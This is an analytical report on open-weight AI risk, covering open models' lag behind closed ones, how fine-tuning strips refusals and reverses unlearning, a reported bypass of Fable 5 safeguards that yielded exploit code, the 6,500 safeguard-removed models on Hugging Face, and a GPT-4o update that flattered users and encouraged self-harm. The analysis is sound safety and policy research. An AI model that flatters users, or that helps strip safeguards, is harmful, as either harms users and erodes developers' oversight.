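| Who measured it | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
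| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why one lag can shrink while another grows

AISI found open-weight models catching up, while Epoch AI found them falling slightly further behind. Both findings could be right, because AISI tested cyber skills and Epoch AI tested a broad range of skills. A developer that focuses on code may catch up in cyber skills while falling further behind in other areas. Epoch AI's analysis also covered only the period up to 28 May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model behind AISI's headline result, on 16 June.

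The two groups also measure the lag at different times. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag when an open-weight model has just come out and the lag is smallest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in the window, including the weeks when no new open-weight model appears. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leading closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months instead of four. That two-month difference is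 larger than the one-month change between Epoch AI's two estimates, so the change is weak evidence about the trend.

A lag in months also differs from a gap in ability. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index of general ability in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model by then scored 60. If closed models suddenly improve, the gap in ability widens at once, but the open-weight model still matches the same older model, so the lag does not jump. Epoch AI's average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and it estimates that the leading models improve by 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress, nearly twice the headline lag.

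Some tests can't show a gap between models that all score near the maximum. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but at 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. Pilz and colleagues predict that gaps will narrow on tests like the first, because once the leaders reach a ceiling, more efficiency does little for them but keeps helping everyone else.

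Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models in particular. Epoch AI says these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 despite having matched it on cyber. Epoch AI also points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, which hides part of the gap. Both problems bias its four-month estimate downward, so the real gap in general ability is probably longer.

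### Published, cheap and able to run at home

The lag figures measure the time until a model's weights are public, but most people still can't run the largest models on their own computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few people own. A well-funded criminal group could rent such chips on the day of release, but most individuals would need someone else to host the model.

Hosting is already cheap. AISI compared the cost of runs with different models on its simulated network, limiting each run to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

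Those 71 runs would not be as good, though. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders. The savings are still real for work that the cheaper model can do, as shown by AISI's fairer comparison, which covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

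AISI didn't run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so the real computing costs may differ from these prices. The prices also leave out the hardware and skill someone would need to run a private copy. An attacker using Claude, however, would have to spend time getting round its safeguards and replacing banned accounts, which could easily cost more than $85.

A company that hosts a model can apply deployment safeguards if it chooses to, and its customers usually have to pay in some way. Neither obstacle remains when the model runs on a computer the user already owns. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's work that extends to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate of this kind.

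If that lag still held and applied to cyber skills, the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would reach gaming computers between October 2026 and April 2027, but both assumptions are very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A single home graphics card would also take far longer than a data centre to process 100 million tokens. Even a lag of 18 months would leave little time to replace old hospital equipment or rewrite the software in a water plant.

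### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Leaders can stay ahead by spending more. Pilz and colleagues report that companies' investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase coming from the largest investors. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3. In the rough formula above, such spending lengthens the delay by raising the ratio of leaders' budgets to others'. Leaders have also stopped publishing many of their training methods, so others must rediscover them or hire people who know them.

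Chips matter for the same reason, since money is of little use to a developer that can't buy enough of them. Shortages and government restrictions on sales slow followers' training and limit how many copies of a finished model they can run. Yet less compute has not kept followers as far behind as the formula suggests. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which should mean a delay of about two years. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and training methods may now improve faster than they did in GPT-3's day, but the gap between the expected and actual delay is still large.

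*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers, may explain some of the difference. The student learns from worked solutions and skips much of the costly trial and error that produced them. Its developer needs only the same access to the teacher that a customer has.

This suggests that keeping a model away from the public should slow distillation, because outsiders then have no answers to collect. It also suggests that distillation spreads some abilities better than others. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading US models. The headline gives distillation as a possible explanation. Filters on closed models may keep finished exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into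 a system) out of the answers customers receive, so the student model sees few examples. If so, deployment safeguards on a closed model would help slow the spread of a skill, as well as prevent misuse by the model's own users. The Kimi result fits this idea but is far from proving it, since less compute or weaker training could produce the same gap.

The lag also depends on whether capable developers want to publish their models' weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others private. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Only a few companies, most of them Chinese, release open-weight models near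 the top of these rankings. If they all stopped, the public lag would start growing immediately, even if their private models kept improving.

Theft of a leading model's weights could remove the lag. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might attempt it. A state that succeeded would probably keep the model for its own use, which would leave the lag unchanged for everyone else. A thief who posted the weights online would give everyone the capability at once, without the usual months of warning.

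### When only one developer is careful

If the lag is short, a safeguard that only one developer applies protects society only briefly. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 attackers, there were 0.145 expected successes a year when 5% had AI assistance and 0.91 when 90% did. Suppose one company has a model that could provide this assistance, and its restrictions hold the share at 5% until an equally capable open-weight model appears. The restrictions prevent about 0.32 successes if the lag is five months and 0.64 if it is ten. Once the open-weight model is available, they achieve much less, although the company still bears their cost and its honest customers still run into refusals.

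That calculation slightly understates what the safeguards achieve. Some attackers stay with the service they know, as the bird-flu researcher did with Claude, so the restrictions still stop a few people. The company will also have newer models by then, and the same safeguards will restrict access to any capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. A company that stays ahead can keep delaying each new capability's arrival in open-weight models by a few months. Defenders have at most those months to prepare, and less if nobody notices the capability immediately.

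An attacker doesn't need the best model. If a model is capable enough to break into a hospital's network, later advances in closed models don't make the hospital safer unless someone uses them to protect it. So it matters which developers a rule covers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, but as of August 2026 it didn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a review can delay a capability's first appearance, but it doesn't directly restrict the second developer to reach it.

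### Why the next lag may be different

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones has varied, and an average of the following two cases would have predicted neither well. Using a single benchmark, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, DeepSeek released a capable open-weight one four months later, though it didn't fully match OpenAI's.

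The measured cyber lags mostly describe how long it took to match closed models from before April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared that month, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. AISI says its measured lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat these jumps. Matching them might take longer if the leaders found something that is hard to copy, or less time, since followers now know it can be done and Z.ai made its gains with GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 instead of building a new model.

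In July, the longer wait looked more likely. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested for cyber capabilities, didn't gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20. About two months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from start to finish on its own. The report was written for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

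## How long do built-in safeguards last after release?

Once people have downloaded a model with advanced cyber skills, the protection from its built-in safeguards depends on how hard they are to undo. Users can remove trained refusals in minutes. Adding knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder, but experimental results differ on how much harder. In one experiment, about 100,000 tokens of extra training made up for the missing knowledge, while in another, 300 million tokens were not enough.

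### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns about viruses, explosives and computer break-ins before refusal training begins. Refusal training changes what the model tends to say when asked about these subjects, but most of what it learned stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, reports the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If someone removes that training, the model can use the knowledge it already had.

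Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of training examples can undo safety training. Several of them work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Removing refusals doesn't have to reduce a model's general ability much either, because so little of the model has to change. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answered harmless questions after losing their safeguards. They found, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, that some removal methods did less damage than others. Someone who wants a useful model will presumably choose one of the less damaging methods.

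### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the *safety gap* as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The direct way to measure it would be to ask for help with real attacks and compare the replies with experts' answers, but publishing such a test could itself be dangerous. They use a substitute:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

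Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. Suppose a large model has 80% accuracy and complies with 5% of harmful requests, or 95% once its refusals are gone. Its score rises from 0.04 to 0.76, a gap of 0.72. A small model with the same refusals but 40% accuracy goes from 0.02 to 0.38, a gap of 0.36. (These numbers are invented.)

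Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion *parameters* (weights). The gap was wider in larger models.

The exact values deserve little weight. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge appears to have some dangerous capability. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model is as accurate about weapons as about the harmless material. The direction is easier to believe, because larger models generally have more knowledge and refusals hide that knowledge without removing it. An assessor who sees a large model refuse nearly everything therefore learns very little about what a modified copy could do.

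### Erosion by ordinary fine-tuning

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is attacking them. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, according to Tse and colleagues. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions about insurance, tests it only on that task and puts it on a website. Unless somebody also repeats the safety tests, the company may not notice that the model now answers requests it used to refuse.

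Dombrowski and colleagues point out that malicious users could then get help from the company's model without modifying anything themselves. The company could add more refusal training, but only if it knew there was a problem.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

*Unlearning* is meant to suppress the hazardous knowledge itself. In one widely tested version, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity becomes close to random when the hazardous subject comes up but stays much the same on other subjects. The model then answers questions about the hazardous subject badly even when it doesn't refuse.

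But the knowledge seems to remain in the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used this method to suppress a model's knowledge of medicine, a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. At first the model was much worse at predicting medical text than models trained on hardly any medical data, but it improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

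Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that other researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten examples were enough, none of them related to the suppressed subject. A model could hardly relearn a subject from ten unrelated examples, so unlearning must have left the knowledge in the model.

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make a safeguard harder to undo. Typically the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model, then adjusts the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack, even the best defences hold for only several hundred *steps*, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a small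 batch of examples. Counts of examples and steps are not directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues clearly regard the outside results as worse.

One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can try something else. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

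### Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to keep the models from learning biology related to biological weapons, and measured their knowledge of it with questions that are fairly harmless in themselves.

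The researchers listed terms typical of the subject and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. In their weaker filter, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

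A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer. To measure knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

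The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a leading defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

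O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. They think good training material may be the bigger obstacle. The project that supplied theirs reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise to assemble. Still, it's unclear how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

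The models were also small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own defence, which is a reason for some caution given how tamper-resistant training fared when outsiders tested it. Other groups have since studied filtering, though.

### What later experiments found

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical content from the training data. They removed either whole documents or only the medical words and passages within them (*token filtering*). With document filtering, their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, it was about as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.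 Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would make it annoying to use.

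When the researchers tried to teach the models medicine again, document filtering held up less well than O'Brien's results would suggest. Undoing it took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning, while undoing the most effective form of token filtering took 13 times as much. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to the computation used to train them, so results from small models may overstate how well all of these defences work.

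Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the pre-training data and, at regular intervals during pre-training, used some of them to train the model to predict such text badly. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during pre-training |
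|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, restoring the medical knowledge took about 100,000 tokens of text after document filtering alone and about 2 million, 20 times as many, after suppression. But 100,000 tokens is only about the length of a novel, and both amounts are far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien's filtered models withstood.

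The comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the totals, because the two experiments measured different things. An unfiltered model with a billion parameters doesn't know much medicine, so it is easy to match, and a model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues used factual questions to test larger models that had trained on far more text. Even the twentyfold advantage has a limit. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning and tested their larger models on medical questions, the suppressed models still scored below the document-filtered ones but ended up level with the token-filtered ones.

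Filtering doesn't always work in practice either. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They say such differences are hard to explain because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the hazardous subject to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

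### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that would be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with a summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the summaries, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

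This matters less if the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can look something up, so can the person using it, so the model gives them little uplift. But a novice may find the right paper and not understand it, and a model that explains it well still seems to help. On the other hand, human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with an internet connection.

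### Can filtering work for programming?

Filtering training data works best for removing precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works poorly for general tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests, because these require no specialised knowledge.

Programming is hard to filter for a different reason. Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit, and Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding skills are highly valuable for legitimate work. A developer could remove published exploits and accounts of break-ins from the training data, but the model would still learn how software works, and therefore a good deal about how it fails.

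Nobody has yet shown where to draw the line between text about hacking and text about programming, and Casper and colleagues list the question as open. There are reasons to doubt that the two can be cleanly separated. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Filtering out medical text also made their own models slightly worse at biology, and hacking probably overlaps more with programming than medicine does with biology. In the title of its GLM-5.3 announcement, Z.ai calls the model's cyber capabilities "emergent". If that means they came with better coding in general, removing text about hacking might not have prevented them.

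Developers may not have to discard the skill entirely. Tse and colleagues describe work that confines selected capabilities to separate modules during pre-training, so the developer can leave those modules out of the public version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, and someone would still have to decide which parts of programming belong in the hacking module.

### Why the first removal matters most

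One skilled team can share an unrestricted copy with everyone else, as Tse and colleagues also point out, so overall risk depends much more on the cost of removing the safeguards the first time than on the average cost of removing them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would remove a safeguard if it cost them $100, but only 20 would if it cost $10,000. If nobody shared the results, the higher cost would cut the number of people with an unrestricted model by 98%. But if each of the 20 has an independent 10% chance of sharing a copy, there is an 88% chance that at least one does, and then everyone else can download it. If an even tougher safeguard left only two people willing to pay, that chance would fall to 19%. So a more durable safeguard may do little to protect society until hardly anyone is both able and willing to remove it, but beyond that point it can help a lot.

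People's willingness to remove a safeguard depends on what it blocks. Refusals get in the way of many people with harmless purposes, so copies without them are in demand, and people have already made thousands. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to restore a model's knowledge of weapons-related biology, so a filter on a narrow subject like that might last longer than the $100 computing bill would lead one to expect. This would not apply to a filter on hacking skills, because security professionals need those skills for their work.

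A training-data filter can also stop protecting society, even if no one breaks it, once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model trained without one. That could easily happen before anyone has assembled the data to restore the filtered model's missing knowledge.

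## Can a widely distributed model be patched or recalled?

People eventually find a flaw in almost every model, such as a safeguard that fails or a behavior that harms ordinary users. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can fix the flaw for everyone at once, but one that has published the weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

### One flaw in two systems

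In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users didn't have to install anything to get the fix.

Suppose OpenAI had instead found this fault in its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It could have trained a corrected version, published it and warned people about the old one. Everyone with a copy would have had to hear the warning, download the new file, check that their software still worked with it, and replace the old file. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. There are fewer users than downloads, since one company's machines may download the same file many times, but many copies would still need replacing.

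OpenAI also couldn't have contacted the people who had copies of the model. Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without creating an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Most downloaded models have no register of owners like the one a carmaker can use to recall cars with faulty brakes.

Derivative models make patching harder. If a company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to answer questions about tax, its version would inherit the flaw, and correcting the original would not fix that version. The company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model or repair its own version separately. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them. A popular hosted model creates the same dependence, but its host can apply the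 fix for every customer.

The GPT-4o case also illustrates a drawback of central updates. Users received the faulty version the same way they received the repair, with no say in either. Someone running a downloaded model could have tested the new version and kept the old one if they disliked the change.

### How far an update reaches

Suppose people hold 100,000 copies of an open-weight model that gives dangerous advice when someone words a question in a certain way. Of these, 99,000 belong to people who would rather the model didn't, and 1,000 to people who want the advice. The developer publishes a corrected version, and 95% of the first group install it.

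| Invented case | Flawed copies nobody wants flawed | Flawed copies kept for misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 95% of unwilling holders update | 4,950 | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| 99% of unwilling holders update | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| 95% update where they can, but 15,000 use derivatives that nobody corrects | 19,200 | 1,000 | 20,200 |

If 95% of users update, accidental exposure falls by 95%, but deliberate misuse doesn't fall at all. The total drops by 94%, which is a poor measure of the reduction in risk if most of the expected harm comes from the 1,000 deliberate misusers. Persuading more people to update doesn't help with that group. If the model were hosted, they would get the corrected version whether they wanted it or not.

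If 15,000 of the unwilling holders use derivative models whose makers have lost interest, as in the last row, accidental exposure falls by only 81%, even though everyone else is as diligent as before.

Ordinary software offers a rough guide to whether 95% is realistic. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014, let outsiders read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues estimated that it had affected 24% to 55% of popular websites that used encryption. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of popular websites that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. So roughly 88% to 95% of the affected sites had fixed the problem by then.

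Heartbleed was a favourable case because it was in the news, many of the sites had professional administrators, and practically none of their owners wanted to keep the flaw. Connected devices such as home routers and cameras tend to do worse, because many owners don't know that an update exists and some manufacturers stop issuing them. A downloaded model is probably more like a router than a website, at least when a hobbyist runs it. Its weights don't update automatically, as a phone's software can, and announcing a fix tells attackers what to look for in copies that people haven't updated.

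People abandon old models for reasons unrelated to safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. As people switch to newer models, older flawed ones gradually fall out of use without a recall. Some attackers may switch too, though to a more capable model.

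### A hosted model withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

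A report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it claims blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

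Anthropic recalled a model and patched it with a new classifier in less than a month, and none of its customers could keep using the old version. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and it addresses only one bypass technique. Anthropic expects people to find others, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

A host therefore needs to keep monitoring for bypasses after it fixes a flaw. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study them. It has also proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could obtain it. In the worst cases, the company promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The developer of an open-weight model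 could use the same scores to decide how urgently to warn people, but could not block the bypass on their machines.

It is less clear how much the suspension improved safety. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers had found. But if the result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have produced the same exploit with another model that day. Recalling a model removes only its marginal risk, which may be small when substitutes are available.

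The order was also legally unusual. The Commerce Department imposed it in a private letter under export-control rules, and Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it raised questions about whether such rules can govern access to an AI model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

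### A downloadable model removed from its official page

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator from 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He had detected many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs that developers used to train the Stable Diffusion models.

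The organisation behind LAION-5B took the dataset down immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later. These steps help developers who train new models, but they don't change models already trained on the old data. Thiel therefore wanted the older Stable Diffusion models withdrawn too. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering them for download, particularly versions that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images.

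The version that the Stanford researchers had called the most popular for explicit imagery stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when Runway, the company that had posted it, removed it. A Berkeley researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

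The model is still easy to find. Comfy-Org hosts an archive on Hugging Face itself, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, with a file it describes as identical to the one Runway took down. The archive's stated purpose is to help people who need old models to test software. Another Hugging Face account, ckpt, hosts what appears from its name to be the same model, and its page shows 9,410 downloads in one month.

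Removing the official page probably stopped some newcomers who followed an old link. Nobody can tell from that download figure how far use fell, because there are no comparable counts from before and after the removal. Thiel hoped to drive the model off legitimate platforms and didn't expect to erase every private copy. Even that modest aim wasn't met while an identical file remained on the platform that had hosted the original.

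Runway also acted very late. People had been able to download the model since 2022, and anyone already using it to make abusive images would have had a copy. Removing a download page doesn't stop these people from using their copies, just as an update doesn't reach the 1,000 people in the invented example.

### What hosting platforms can take down

Removing a model from a platform stops new downloads there, and faster removal leaves far fewer copies in circulation. At the rate people downloaded ckpt's copy of Stable Diffusion, about 300 a day, removing a model after one day would leave around 300 copies, and removing it after a month would leave over 9,000. But any one of the first 300 people to download it could upload it somewhere else.

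Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that its users had made to imitate real people. Users had saved many of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted about 5,000. If those all came from the deleted set, roughly a tenth reappeared on the best-known alternative site, so the deletion may well have made most of the models harder for a casual user to find. This is the closest example in this section to a measured success, but the count covers only models on offer. People could have kept using all 50,000 in private or moved to sites that nobody counted.

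Hugging Face didn't remove the re-uploaded models consistently either. After journalists sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed some, left others up and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders the journalists had named, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

In November 2026 the AI publication Transformer reported on how Hugging Face handles models for cyberattacks. A Taiwanese article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), summarises the investigation's main findings. By July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Its policy forbids models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose description advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but it left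 up other models from the same uploader, including some labelled as unrestricted. One GLM-5.3 derivative on the platform supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face's policy seems to catch uploaders who announce a forbidden purpose. An uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander description, and a model that never refuses requests can still help with an attack. Testing each model's behaviour would be more reliable than reading its description, but Hugging Face would need to test an enormous number of models and decide how many refusals are enough.

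Deleting all 6,500 would also have drawbacks. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards, who has an interest in defending it, claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, thinks free release of these models carries clear risks, but he agrees that defenders use them to investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks.

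Hugging Face could also let only verified members upload, an option Clubic mentions for open platforms, mainly as a protection against hackers. This would make it harder for banned uploaders to return, but also harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Irene Solaiman, the company's policy director, worries about open AI closing itself off in this way. The restriction also wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

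### Companies that run models for other people

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own machines, without downloading them. If Fireworks, one such company, replaced a flawed model with a corrected one, every customer using that model there would get the fix, just as with a closed model. One copy at a busy provider may serve thousands of people, so replacing it could prevent more accidents than updating thousands of laptops.

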